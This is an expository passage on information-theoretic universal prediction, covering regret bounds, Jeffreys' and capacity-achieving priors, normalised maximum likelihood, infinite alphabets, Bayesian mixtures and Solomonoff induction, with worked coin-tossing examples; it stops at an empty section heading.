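For coins, C_J is π, and the mixture under Jeffreys' prior is the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule. After 1,023 tosses, the standard error of the estimated probability of heads is 1.6 percentage points for a fair coin and 0.3 for a 99% coin. An interval of fixed width near 99% therefore contains about five times as many distinguishable coins as one near 50%, and Jeffreys' prior is about five times as dense there. More generally, as Barron and colleagues note, Jeffreys' prior gives equal probability to all small regions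 of equal size in KL divergence. It is the same prior whether one describes a coin by its probability of heads, the square of that probability or the odds. A uniform prior depends on the description, because a prior that is uniform in the probability is not uniform in the odds.

| True probability of heads | Uniform prior (Laplace) | Jeffreys' prior (Krichevsky–Trofimov) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
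| 0.90 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

The table gives the expected regret in bits over 1,023 tosses. Equal regret makes Jeffreys' prior nearly optimal under the min-max criterion. The capacity always lies between a mixture's average regret and its worst regret, so when all the regrets are equal, they equal the capacity. For the class of all coins at n = 1,023, this puts the capacity at about 4.6 bits, as if the class held 24 perfectly distinguishable coins.

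The last row of the table is an exception because the Fisher information is infinite for a two-headed coin, so the formula fails. The regret there stays about 1.2 bits above that of the other coins however large n is. Jeffreys' prior puts almost no weight on coins biased enough to be affected, so its average regret still approaches the capacity, but its worst regret does not. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (Takeuchi and Barron, 2024) describes a fix that uses priors with slightly more weight near the boundary, which tend towards Jeffreys' prior as n grows.

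Statisticians reached the same prior by a different route. Clarke and Ghosal's *High dimensional reference priors* credits Ibragimov and Hasminsky with showing in 1973 that Jeffreys' prior asymptotically maximises the mutual information between parameter and data. In 1979 José Bernardo proposed such priors for Bayesian statistics because they let the statistician learn as much as possible from the data on average. He called them *reference priors*.

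A forecaster who gives all biases equal weight has an average regret of about 4.4 bits over 1,023 tosses if she uses Laplace's rule and about 4.6 bits if she uses Krichevsky and Trofimov's. This difference of 0.2 bits does not grow with n. Switching to Krichevsky and Trofimov's rule also reduces her regret on a two-headed coin from 10 bits to 5.8, and that reduction gets larger as n increases. Someone who truly believes in the uniform prior should still prefer Laplace's rule, but switching would raise her average regret only slightly.

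### The worst sequence

Expected regret assumes that some model in the class generates the data. In 1987 the information theorist Yuri Shtarkov dropped the assumption and asked for the smallest possible regret on the worst sequence, measured against whichever model fits that sequence best:

choose Q to minimise max_x log₂ [max_θ P_θ(x)/Q(x)]

This problem has an explicit solution. With two tosses of a coin of unknown bias, the best-fitting coin gives two heads a probability of 1, and likewise two tails. It gives ¼ to heads–tails and ¼ to tails–heads. No forecaster can match all four numbers, because they add up to 2.5. Dividing them by 2.5 gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which is a proper distribution, with a regret of log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 bits on every sequence. In general, the *normalised maximum likelihood* (NML) distribution is

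Q(x) = max_θ P_θ(x)/S, where S = Σ_x max_θ P_θ(x)

and its regret is log₂ S on every sequence. Any other distribution must give some sequence a lower probability than NML does, since both sets of probabilities add up to one. On that sequence its regret is higher than log₂ S, so NML is the only min-max solution.

| Heads in four tosses | Laplace | Krichevsky–Trofimov | NML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2.32 | 1.87 | 1.69 |
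| 1 or 3 | 1.08 | 1.43 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.42 | 1.69 |

After only four tosses, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule's worst-case regret is within 0.2 bits of the lowest achievable. The worst case is again a sequence of all heads or all tails.

For smooth families with a finite C_J, Takeuchi and Barron give the asymptotic regrets of the two min-max problems side by side:

worst sequence: (k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ C_J

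worst expected regret: (k/2) log₂(n/2πe) + log₂ C_J

The two values differ only by the e, which makes the worst-sequence value higher by (k/2) log₂ e, or 0.72 bits per parameter. For 1,023 tosses of a coin, the worst-sequence value is about 5.3 bits and the other is about 4.6. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, report the same gap for Gaussian data with unit variance whose unknown mean lies in a bounded region. The gap equals the average amount by which the best-fitting model beats the true one, so it reflects a tougher benchmark, not a worse forecast. Measuring expected regret against the best-fitting model too makes the gap vanish asymptotically. Takeuchi and Barron remark that this should be surprising, since one would expect regret to be much higher when protecting against every conceivable sequence than when protecting against every model in the class.

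NML has practical drawbacks. Its forecasts, like the min-max forecasts for expected regret, depend on how many tosses will be scored. After one head, it puts the probability of another at 0.80 if the sequence has two tosses and at 0.79 if it has four, while the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule forecasts 0.75 in either case. Computing S also requires summing over all possible sequences, although for coins summing over the number of heads is enough.

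The two problems differ more fundamentally outside the *exponential families*, the classes such as coins and Gaussians in which a fixed number of averages summarises all the information in the data about θ. Under expected regret, some mixture of the models is always as good as any rival, but this can fail for regret on the worst sequence. In other smooth families, the likelihood of some sequences has a narrower peak around θ̂ than the Fisher information predicts, so a mixture under Jeffreys' prior gives those sequences too little probability. They are rare under every model in the class, so they hardly affect the expected regret. Takeuchi and Barron found that for such families no prior confined to the model class attains the min-max value asymptotically. They solved this by putting a small part of the prior weight on distributions just outside the class.

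### Is the min-max regret pessimistic?

Every forecaster's regret under its worst model is at least the min-max regret. But the worst model may be unusual, and some other forecast might do far better on all the rest. Feder and Merhav raise this objection themselves, and Barron and colleagues call it a "nagging suspicion".

Jorma Rissanen, an information theorist at IBM, answered it for smooth families in 1984. As Barron and colleagues state his theorem, take any predictive distribution Q and any positive number ε, however small. Then

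D(P_θ||Q) ≥ (1−ε)(k/2) log₂ n

for every θ outside a set whose volume goes to zero as n grows. The theorem requires estimates of θ whose errors shrink as 1/√n and are asymptotically Gaussian, a condition that many common families meet.

A counting argument explains the result. With a million tosses, the coins divide into about 1,000 intervals of width 1/√n, and the observed frequency of heads usually falls in or near the true coin's interval. The law gives a regret of about 10 bits. To have a regret of only 5 bits under some coin, Q must assign a probability of roughly 2⁻⁵ to the set of sequences whose frequency of heads is close to that coin's bias. These sets do not overlap for well-separated coins, and their probabilities under Q can add up to at most 1. Q can therefore have a regret of 5 bits in only about 32 of the 1,000 intervals. In general, Q can halve the regret in only about n^¼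 of the n^½ intervals, a share that shrinks to zero as n grows.

Merhav later used the same reasoning to show that if a class has a universal code whose redundancy falls fast enough, there is a limit on how quickly any estimator can converge to the true parameter, except perhaps on a vanishingly small set of parameter values.

Rissanen's argument depends on the smoothness of the family. Merhav and Feder (1995), in *A strong version of the redundancy-capacity theorem of universal coding*, replaced (k/2) log₂ n by the capacity C, which exists for any class. They proved that, for any positive g, every predictive distribution has a regret of at least C − g bits except on a set of models whose total weight under the capacity-achieving prior w* is less than e · 2⁻ᵍ. If the capacity is 100 bits, for example, a forecaster's regret can be below 90 bits only on models that together make up less than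 0.27% of that prior. Their applications include sources whose parameters occasionally change abruptly, and families in which the number of parameters grows with n.

The min-max predictor's regret never exceeds C, so the new lower bound implies that its regret is close to C for most models, as measured by w*. In their 1998 survey, Merhav and Feder picture these models as lying near the surface of a sphere centred on the min-max predictor, with KL divergence as the distance. They find this surprising because the theorem assumes almost nothing about the class. The result also gives the min-max regret a meaning when the class is too large for the regret per symbol to vanish, because it shows that most of the models are that hard to learn.

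### A proof for any prior

The 1995 theorem applies to one particular prior, or to priors that nearly achieve the capacity. Theorem 2 of *Hierarchical Universal Coding* (1996) covers every prior and has a shorter proof. It shows that another distribution Q can improve on the mixture Q_w by g bits or more only on models whose total prior weight is at most 2⁻ᵍ, which is the bound used in the earlier comparison of the two criteria.

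The proof begins with normalisation. The probabilities that Q gives to all sequences add up to 1. Restrict the sum to sequences that are possible under the mixture, then multiply and divide each term by Q_w(x):

1 ≥ Σ_x Q_w(x) · [Q(x)/Q_w(x)] = Σ_θ w(θ) Σ_x P_θ(x) · 2^(log₂[Q(x)/Q_w(x)])

The equality follows from the definition of Q_w. For each θ, the inner sum is the expectation of 2 to the power of a random quantity. The function 2ᵘ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality this expectation is at least 2 to the power of the quantity's expectation. Under model θ, the expectation of log₂[Q(x)/Q_w(x)] is the mixture's regret minus the rival's. Hence

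1 ≥ Σ_θ w(θ) · 2^(D(P_θ||Q_w) − D(P_θ||Q))

which is the inequality behind that comparison. The bound follows by Markov's inequality, since a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 can reach 2ᵍ on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵍ of the total weight.

Laplace's rule is the mixture under the uniform prior, so the bound implies that the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule can beat it by one bit or more on at most half of all coin biases. For large n, it does so only for biases within about 0.026 of 0 or 1, which make up about 5% of the range. The bound can be loose, but using it requires no knowledge of the class or the rival.

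With Jeffreys' prior, Feder and Merhav's theorem is also sharper than Rissanen's. Rissanen's lower bound allows a rival distribution to save ε(k/2) log₂ n bits, which grows with n. Feder and Merhav's theorem limits the saving to g bits at every n, except on a set of parameters with prior weight 2⁻ᵍ. It therefore constrains the constant term of the regret as well as the logarithmic term.

### What "most" leaves out

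All these results depend on what "most models" means. Theorem 2 measures "most" by prior weight, so it guarantees nothing about models where the prior is close to zero. If a prior gives a total weight of one in a thousand to coins with more than a 90% chance of heads, a rival can beat the mixture by almost 10 bits on all of them.

The capacity-achieving prior does not avoid the problem, because for a finite alphabet it puts all its weight on a finite number of models. For a single toss and coins of every bias, it gives a weight of ½ each to the always-heads and always-tails coins. The theorem's "most coins" are then just those two, so it does not cover the fair coin, under which the min-max forecast of 50% has no regret. Merhav and Feder regard this as a technical concern, since for many important classes a smooth prior such as Jeffreys' nearly achieves the capacity and gives weight to every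 region. When no such prior exists, Theorem 2 still applies to whatever prior the forecaster picks, but the mixture's regret and the level that rivals cannot beat may then vary greatly from model to model.

A more serious difficulty is that most of the models may be implausible. In the earlier class, where each model fixes an opening sequence of heads and tails, the first 20 tosses have 1,048,576 possible openings and the capacity is 20 bits. No forecaster can keep the regret to 10 bits or less on more than 1,024 of these openings, so over 99.9% of them, weighted by the capacity-achieving prior, are hard to predict. But a forecaster with good reason to expect one of ten particular openings can give each of them a probability of nearly 1/10, for a regret of about 3.3 bits, and her regret on the other million or so matters little.

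The same can happen in a smooth family. A fair coin is a single point in the range of biases, with zero volume and zero weight under Jeffreys' prior, so it can always belong to the exceptional set, even though most people would think it the most likely bias. Suppose a forecaster puts half her prior weight on the fair coin and spreads the other half according to Jeffreys' prior. If the coin is fair, her regret is at most 1 bit however many tosses follow, while the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule has a regret of 4.6 bits after 1,023 tosses. For any other bias, her regret exceeds that rule's by at most 1 bit.

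## 1978 to 2008: classes too large for a uniform guarantee

For coins, dice and other smooth families, the min-max regret grows like log n, so the regret per symbol goes to zero under every model. Many natural classes are far larger, such as when someone predicting text assumes only that its statistics stay the same throughout and doesn't know how many different words to expect. For such classes, the min-max regret can grow in proportion to n, or be infinite from the first symbol. The min-max predictor may then learn nothing, even from a very simple source, whereas a mixture can still learn the simple sources if its prior gives them enough weight.

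### Strong and weak universality

Theorists distinguish several strengths of guarantee. In the terms of Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat (2008), in *Coding on countably infinite alphabets*, a class has a *strong rate* ρ(n) if some predictor Q satisfies

D(P_θ||Q) ≤ ρ(n) for every θ and n

and a *weak rate* ρ(n) if some Q satisfies

D(P_θ||Q) ≤ C(θ) · ρ(n) for every θ and n

where the constant C(θ) may differ from model to model. Either rate is useful only if ρ(n)/n goes to zero. A useful strong rate is a uniform guarantee. A weak rate tells the forecaster how fast her regret will grow, but not how large it will be. In the earlier class of sequences that eventually consist only of heads, the mixture's regret under the j-th model is at most j bits. That class therefore has the constant weak rate ρ(n) = 1, with C = j, although it has no useful strong rate.

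Weak universality asks for less than a weak rate, because the regret per symbol may vanish at an entirely different speed under each model. (Boucheron and colleagues call this property "feeble" universality, to avoid confusion with a weak rate.)

| Class | Useful strong rate | Useful weak rate | Weakly universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins of every bias | log n | log n | yes |
| Markov sources of every finite order, finite alphabet | none | log n | yes |
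| All stationary ergodic sources, finite alphabet | none | none | yes |
| Independent symbols with finite entropy, infinite alphabet | none | none | no |

### Stationary sources

A source is *stationary* if each pattern's probability is the same at every position, and *ergodic* if the long-run frequency of each pattern almost always equals its probability. Coins of fixed bias are stationary and ergodic, and so are many sources with long memories.

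A simple construction shows why this class has no uniform guarantee. Repeating any block of 1,000 binary symbols forever, starting at a random point in the block, gives a stationary ergodic source. Its first 1,000 symbols are one of at most 1,000 rotations of the block, so their entropy is at most 10 bits. With an even prior on all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ blocks, the mixture gives every sequence of 1,000 symbols the same probability, so its loss is 1,000 bits and its average regret is at least 990 bits. Every predictor therefore has a regret of at least 990 bits under some source in the class. The same argument works for sequences of any length n, using a block of n symbols.

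Each of these sources is eventually easy to learn, since the repetition becomes obvious after the first 1,000 symbols. Merhav and Feder note that the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, a widely used compression method, is weakly universal for all stationary ergodic sources with a finite alphabet. However, Shields (1993) proved in *Universal redundancy rates do not exist* that this class does not have even a weak rate. In Debowski's (2015) form of the theorem, for any code and any function ρ(n) that grows more slowly than n, some ergodic source has a regret above ρ(n) at infinitely many n. The block construction needed a different source for each n, whereas here a single source works for infinitely many n because it can contain new structure at ever larger scales.

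Restricting the class does not necessarily help. *B-processes* are the sources produced by applying a fixed, time-invariant transformation to independent symbols. *Universal Redundancy Rates for the Class of B-Processes Do Not Exist* (1995) shows that they have no universal redundancy rate either, and concludes that theorists must analyse each smaller class directly.

Debowski's later paper *Regular Hilberg Processes* (2015) illustrates the difficulty with sources for which every code is far longer, on average, than the entropy. For one setting of the construction, the entropy of n symbols under each source is at most of order √n, but any single code needs at least about n/log n bits on average over the sources. The regret per symbol can still vanish, but the lower bound on it falls only like 1/log n. Halving that bound requires squaring the length of the sequence, for example from a thousand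 symbols to a million.

### Infinite alphabets

With infinitely many possible symbols, no sequence of codes works for every distribution, even when the draws are independent. Györfi, Páli and van der Meulen (1994), in *There is no Universal Source Code for an Infinite Source Alphabet*, proved that for every sequence of codes there is a distribution with finite entropy under which the regret is infinite at every n.

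The construction sorts the positive integers into groups, with 2ᵏ integers in group k. The forecaster knows the probability of each group, which is proportional to 1/k² from the second group on. Only one integer in each group ever occurs, and she does not know which until she sees it. After any finite number of draws, infinitely many groups remain unseen. For each unseen group k, she has to spread the group's probability over 2ᵏ candidates, which adds about k bits to her loss if that group comes up next. Her expected regret on the next symbol is therefore roughly the sum of k · 1/k² = 1/k over the unseen groups, which is infinite. Someone who knew the integers would be uncertain only about the group, and the entropy of the group distribution is finite.

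She cannot avoid this by dividing probability unevenly within the groups. At least half of the integers in group k must get at most 2/2ᵏ of the group's probability, so an integer chosen at random from the group has at least a 50% chance of giving her a loss of k − 1 bits or more.

*A unified approach to weak universal source coding* (Kieffer, 1978) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for weak universality. As Györfi and colleagues restate the criterion for stationary ergodic sources, there must be one fixed distribution for a single symbol whose KL divergence from every source's single-symbol distribution is finite. The uniform distribution always meets this condition when the alphabet is finite. For an infinite alphabet, a standard code for integers meets it for every source whose symbol X has a finite expected log X. The code that Boucheron and colleagues use takes about log₂ x + 2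 log₂(1 + log₂ x) + 1 bits for the integer x, or 29 bits for one million. Györfi and colleagues accept that most realistic sources have a finite expected log X, and call their own counterexample "mainly of theoretical interest".

A uniform guarantee requires a common limit on the probabilities of rare symbols. Boucheron and colleagues study *envelope classes*, in which the symbols are independent and the probability of symbol x never exceeds a given function f(x). They prove that the min-max regret is finite if and only if the sum of f(x) over all x is finite. In that case the regret per symbol also goes to zero, so an envelope class has either a uniform guarantee or an infinite min-max regret. If the sum is infinite, one can divide the alphabet into infinitely many separate stretches and define a distribution on each that stays within the envelope. A single symbol then identifies which of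 these distributions produced it, and a class with infinitely many perfectly distinguishable models has infinite capacity.

When the sum is finite, the forecaster can treat the first u symbols as an ordinary finite alphabet and handle the rest separately. The regret is at most

n · F(u) · log₂ e + ((u−1)/2) · log₂ n + 2

where F(u) is the sum of f(x) over all x above u. A higher cutoff u reduces the first term and increases the second. With f(x) = 3/x² and a million symbols, the best cutoff is near 660, and the bound is about 13,100 bits, or 0.013 bits per symbol. For an envelope proportional to x^−α, the min-max regret grows like n^(1/α), up to a logarithmic factor. For an exponentially falling envelope it grows only like (log n)². A forecaster who knows that the tail follows some power law, but not which, loses the uniform guarantee. Any weak rate for the union of these classes must be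 nearly proportional to n, although an adaptive code that estimates the tail is still weakly universal.

The two min-max problems nearly coincide for smooth families, but they can also differ greatly when the alphabet is infinite. Suppose source k produces the symbol k with probability 1/log₂ k and otherwise produces 0. Identifying k takes about log₂ k bits, but the first draw is k only with probability 1/log₂ k, so the expected number of bits is about one for every k. The min-max expected regret is therefore finite, while the regret on the worst sequence is infinite because the probabilities 1/log₂ k have an infinite sum.

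### Every coin and every sequence

A small example shows how each criterion behaves when the class is too large. A forecaster must predict n = 1,000 binary symbols. Her class contains every biased coin and, for each possible sequence of 1,000 symbols, a model that predicts that sequence with certainty.

The 2¹⁰⁰⁰ fixed sequences alone determine the min-max solution. Because the class includes them, every Q has a regret of at least 1,000 bits under some model, as with the openings in the earlier example. The uniform distribution gives every sequence probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so its regret under any model is 1,000 bits minus that model's entropy, and never exceeds 1,000 bits. The capacity is therefore 1,000 bits. Any other Q gives some sequence a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and has a regret above 1,000 bits under that sequence's model, so the uniform distribution is the only min-max predictor.

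It forecasts 50% on every toss, even after 900 heads in 999 tosses. If the source is a coin with a 90% chance of heads, the entropy of the 1,000-toss sequence is 469 bits and the regret is 531 bits. The forecaster would have done far better if she had left the fixed sequences out of the class.

Averaging does not solve the problem by itself. If the forecaster spreads her prior evenly over the fixed sequences, the mixture is again the uniform distribution. Bayesian updating rules out half of the remaining sequences after each toss, but exactly half of those left continue with heads, so her forecast stays at one half. This is the capacity-achieving prior, and it gives no weight to any coin that can land both ways.

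Suppose instead that she puts half of the prior weight on the coins, distributed according to Jeffreys' prior, and the other half evenly on the fixed sequences:

Q(x) = ½ · Q_KT(x) + ½ · 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰

where Q_KT is the Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture. Since Q(x) is at least half of Q_KT(x), her regret is at most 1 bit above that mixture's. For the 90% coin this makes 4.6 + 1 = 5.6 bits. Since Q(x) is also at least half of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, her loss on the worst sequence is at most 1,001 bits. The updating now has something to work with. After nine heads in the first ten tosses, the coins' share of the weight has risen from 50% to 90%, and she forecasts heads with a probability of 83%.

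The exact split hardly matters, as other weights on the coins show:

| Prior weight on the coins | Regret under the 90% coin | Regret on the worst sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 531 | 1,000.0 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 104.6 | 1,000.0 |
| 1/1,000 | 14.6 | 1,000.0 |
| 1/2 | 5.6 | 1,001.0 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 1,005.3 |

Even a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ removes four fifths of the regret. With that prior, the forecaster stays near 50% for roughly the first 195 tosses, until the evidence for a biased coin outweighs the 100 bits against it, and then switches to the observed frequency. In the last row, her prior excludes the fixed sequences. Her worst regret rises by only about 5 bits, because the fair coin is still in the prior and gives every sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The min-max predictor avoids those 5 bits of worst-case regret but loses 526 more bits under the 90% coin.

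This success does not show in the average regret, which is about 503 bits under the half-and-half prior. Nearly all of that comes from the fixed sequences, which no predictor can learn. *Universal noiseless coding* (Davisson, 1973) had called coding universal in a weighted sense when the average regret per symbol goes to zero, or equivalently when the mutual information per symbol does. The mixture fails that standard, at half a bit per symbol, although it learns every coin. Minimising the average led to a useful predictor here, but the minimum value is almost no guide to how that predictor performs under a coin.

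### The dominance bound

The example needed no special property of coins. A mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

Q_w(x) ≥ w(θ) · P_θ(x)

Taking logarithms gives the *dominance bound*

log₂ [P_θ(x)/Q_w(x)] ≤ log₂ [1/w(θ)]

The bound holds for any countable class and for every sequence of any length. Total regret relative to a model with a weight of 1/1,000 is at most 10 bits. The guarantee is non-uniform because it depends on the true model's weight, and in an infinite class some weights must be arbitrarily small.

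A bound on total regret also limits how often the forecasts can be badly wrong. Hutter (2002), in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, shows that the expected sum of squared differences between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities, over all symbols and all time, is at most ln[1/w(θ)]. If the true model of a binary sequence has a weight of 1/1,000, the expected number of next-symbol forecasts that are off by more than 10 percentage points is at most 345, even if the sequence never ends. If the source is deterministic, each time the forecaster considers a wrong symbol most likely, she has given the right one a probability of at most ½ and loses at least 1 bit. With a weight of 1/1,000, she makes at most nine such errors.

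### Mixtures of mixtures

In a continuous class, a single model usually has zero weight, which makes the dominance bound infinite. The half-and-half prior avoided this by treating all the coins as one unit. Feder and Merhav develop this idea for any list of classes and credit it to Boris Ryabko, who had applied it to Markov sources. Such codes are called *twice-universal* because the forecaster knows neither which class is active nor which model within it.

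The predictor averages in two stages. Within class i it forms the mixture Q_i under that class's capacity-achieving prior, and it then averages these mixtures with class weights π_i:

Q(x) = Σ_i π_i · Q_i(x)

If the true model lies in class i, the regret is at most

C_i + log₂(1/π_i)

where C_i is the capacity of that class alone. A more obvious method is to name a class first, at a cost of log₂(1/π_i) bits, and then use that class's code. The mixture is never worse, because it adds up the probabilities from all the classes while the two-part code uses only one.

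For Markov sources, the second term can matter little. A binary source of order i has a separate probability of heads after each of the 2ⁱ possible runs of i symbols, so it has 2ⁱ parameters. For a million symbols, the (k/2) log₂ n rule gives a regret of about 10 bits at order 0, 80 bits at order 3 and 10,200 bits at order 10. If orders 0, 1, 2 and so on have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, not knowing the order adds 1, 4 and 11 bits to these figures. A forecaster who always used the order-10 mixture would have a regret of roughly 10,200 bits even if the source were a coin. Feder and Merhav point out that the Lempel–Ziv algorithm does not fully adapt either, since its regret on a coin stays above the ½ log₂ n that the class of coins requires.

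They also prove a matching lower bound. If the data eventually identify the active class, no predictor's regret is more than a few bits below C_i + log₂(1/π_i), except on models and classes of small prior weight. Once the data clearly favor class i, the other terms in the mixture are negligible, so Q is nearly π_i · Q_i and the dominance bound is tight. If the classes overlap, the regret added to C_i can be smaller than log₂(1/π_i). For instance, under a fair coin, both halves of the coins-and-sequences prior contribute to Q.

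The lower bound depends on the weights π_i but does not determine how to choose them. Feder and Merhav suggest making log₂(1/π_i) a small fraction of C_i, which the forecaster must incur anyway, so richer classes get less weight. If the classes are listed so that the weights never increase, the i-th weight is at most 1/i, so log₂(1/π_i) is at least log₂ i bits. Weights proportional to 1/i^(1+ε), for a small positive ε, nearly achieve this minimum.

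The same method lowers the regret for some of the fixed sequences. Feder and Merhav group them by the number of times each symbol occurs. For 1,000 binary symbols this gives 1,001 groups, one for each possible number of heads. Weighting the groups equally, and the sequences within each group equally, gives Laplace's rule. A particular sequence with 900 heads then has a regret of 474 bits, 464 within its group and 10 for the group, compared with 1,000 under the even prior over all sequences. A sequence with 500 heads has a regret slightly above 1,000, and most sequences have close to 500 heads.

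### All computable models

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff extended the idea to every distribution that a computer program can calculate, and more broadly to every one that a program can approximate from below. Each distribution P_θ has a weight of about 2^(−K(θ)), where K(θ) is the length in bits of its shortest program. Hutter uses the dominance bound to show that the regret is at most K(θ) bits, up to a constant, at any sequence length. If a 1,000-bit program describes the source, the regret over a million symbols averages no more than about 0.001 bits per symbol.

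The assumption that the truth lies in the class is then very weak, since Hutter regards all valid physical theories as computable. But the bound helps only with sources that have short descriptions. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of 1,000 symbols has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the sequence, because there are too few short programs. For nearly all the others, the bound is vacuous at n = 1,000. Also, no program can compute Solomonoff's mixture exactly. A program can approximate it, but nobody can say in advance how long reaching a given accuracy will take.

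### A class of functions

Statisticians often want to predict a label y from an input x without assuming that a few parameters describe the relation between them. A *Gaussian process* is a prior over functions f under which the values of f at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A *kernel* K(x,x′) specifies how strongly f(x) and f(x′) vary together. In logistic regression, for example, the probability of a "yes" label is 1/(1+e^(−f(x))).

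Each single function has zero weight, and the class has infinitely many dimensions, so neither the dominance bound nor the (k/2) log₂ n rule applies. For this setting, Kakade, Seeger and Foster, in *Worst-Case Bounds for Gaussian Process Models*, prove that on every sequence of inputs and labels the mixture's loss exceeds that of any function f by at most

½ ‖f‖² + ½ ln |I + cK| nats

Here ‖f‖ is a norm that measures how complicated f is for the given kernel, K is the matrix of kernel values between the inputs, and c is a constant set by the noise model (¼ for logistic regression). The first term depends on the function, as log(1/w) does, while the second depends only on the inputs and grows with the number of directions in which they differ. For linear functions of d variables, with inputs of length at most 1, the second term is at most (d/2) ln(1 + cn/d), which again grows as half of log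 n per parameter.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels and the kernel equals 1 when an input is compared with itself. If all the inputs are identical, the second term is ½ ln 251, or 4.0 bits. A function that gives "yes" a probability of 90% adds 3.5 bits, for a total of 7.5, close to the regret for the 90% coin. If the inputs are so far apart that the kernel between them is practically zero, the second term is 161 bits and grows in proportion to the number of labels. The norm also grows, because the function needs a separate adjustment for each input. Even if some function predicts every label correctly, the bound can then guarantee a loss of 1.02 bits per label at best, which is worse than forecasting 50% each time. With the same class and prior, the guarantee can therefore be strong or vacuous, depending on how similar the inputs are.

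For regression with Gaussian noise and unbounded outcomes, the min-max regret is infinite because the class contains functions of every size. Kakade and colleagues therefore add ½‖f‖² to the loss of the benchmark, which lowers the regret against complicated functions. They prove that the Bayesian mixture is exactly the min-max predictor for this penalised regret, so the two criteria agree once the prior is included in the benchmark.

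### What the prior buys

An obvious objection is that these guarantees come from the forecaster's choice of prior. She does well on coins because she favoured coins. Someone who favoured sequences with heads at every prime-numbered toss would do well on those instead, and the mathematics does not determine which of them is right.

A prior can improve predictions only by a limited amount, because its weights add up to one. The limit applies to every method of prediction. Averaged over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ fixed sequences, the log loss of any predictive distribution Q is at least 1,000 bits, so a forecaster who considers the sequences equally likely cannot improve on forecasting 50% every time.

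But the added regret is small when there are only a few candidates for special treatment. If ten experts propose ten different priors, a forecaster who gives each a weight of one tenth has at most 3.3 bits more regret than whichever expert turns out best. In the coins-and-sequences example, the forecaster's regret rose by about 1 bit on the worst sequence and fell by over 500 bits under the 90% coin. The min-max criterion also involves such choices, since its result depends on which models are in the class. Excluding the fixed sequences reduces the min-max distribution's regret under that coin from 531 bits to about 5.

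Hutter argues for Solomonoff's prior on the basis of Occam's razor. Any other computable prior improves on the bound K(θ) by at most a constant, roughly the length of the program that computes that prior. The choice of prior therefore hardly matters for very long sequences. It may matter for 1,000 symbols, because the constant could be hundreds of bits and program lengths depend on the programming language.

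The forecaster also does not know which of her bounds applies, because she does not know the true model, but she can observe her own log loss. After 1,000 tosses of the 90% coin it will be around 475 bits. Ignoring the data would have given a loss of 1,000 bits, so she knows that her forecasts have been useful. But a class that contains every fixed sequence includes models that match all the tosses so far and then continue in any way. Her confidence that the next toss will resemble the previous ones therefore still comes from the weight she gave to coins at the start.

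## 2017 to 2022: many parameters and little data

The (k/2) log₂ n rule assumes enough data to measure every parameter, but in many scientific models most parameters have effects too small for any realistic experiment to detect. From 2017 a group of physicists worked out what the min-max criterion gives in such cases. In their examples, extra parameters barely raise the min-max regret, whereas the rule would give a model with 26 parameters a much larger regret than one with three. Jeffreys' prior, which is nearly optimal for coins, performs extremely badly in these examples.

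### A few coins instead of all of them

Unlike Jeffreys' prior, the exact capacity-achieving prior for n tosses puts all its weight on a finite number of biases. Favano, Baniasadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Binomial Channel*, give the first three cases:

| Tosses | Biases with positive weight | Weights | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 15/34, 2/17, 15/34 | 1.09 |
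| 3 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 15/38, 4/19, 15/38 | 1.25 |

For two tosses, the mixture gives two heads a probability of 8/17, so its regret is log₂(17/8), or 1.09 bits, on a two-headed coin and the same on a fair coin. The prior gives no weight to a coin with a 75% chance of heads, but the regret on that coin is only 0.96 bits, so the uniform guarantee holds for it too.

The equal-regret property explains why the prior puts its weight on separate points. If a prior covered a whole interval of biases, the regret would have to equal C throughout that interval. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2018) point out in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* that with finite data the regret is an analytic function of the parameter. Such a function cannot be constant on an interval unless it is constant everywhere, so it usually reaches C only at isolated points.

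The exceptions come from exact symmetries. If the parameter is a position on a circle and the noise is the same at every position, the regret is constant and the best prior is uniform. If the parameter is a vector of bounded length measured with Gaussian noise, the best prior puts its weight on finitely many concentric shells, as Dytso, Yagli and colleagues (2019) note in *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel*.

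### How the points multiply

Mattingly and colleagues also consider a single measurement, with Gaussian noise, of a quantity between 0 and 1. The capacity-achieving prior puts half its weight at each end of the range when the noise is large, and puts all its weight on five points when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

Abbott and Machta (2019), in *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems*, derived that the number of points in the prior grows as L^(4/3) for large L, where L is the length of the range in standard errors. For n repeated measurements, the number therefore grows as n^(2/3). With 64 times as much data, the standard error falls to an eighth and the number of points rises sixteenfold, so the gap between neighbouring points halves even when measured in the new, smaller standard errors. In the interior of the range, the prior becomes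 practically continuous.

Near the ends it does not. For a long sequence of tosses, the coin with any weight that is closest to the always-tails coin is expected to produce about 2.5 heads in the whole sequence. Jeffreys' prior lacks the extra weight at the very ends, so its mixture does worse on a two-headed coin than on others.

The growth law is based on a physicist's approximation and numerical checks, and it is not settled for coins. Favano and colleagues proved that the prior is unique, always includes both ends, and has at most 2 + n/2 points, and that the number of points grows at least as fast as √(n log log n). These bounds are consistent with both n^(2/3) and a rival conjecture of n^(3/4), which also came from numerical evidence. If n grew a thousandfold, the number of points would grow by a factor of 100 under n^(2/3) and 178 under n^(3/4).

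### Two decay rates

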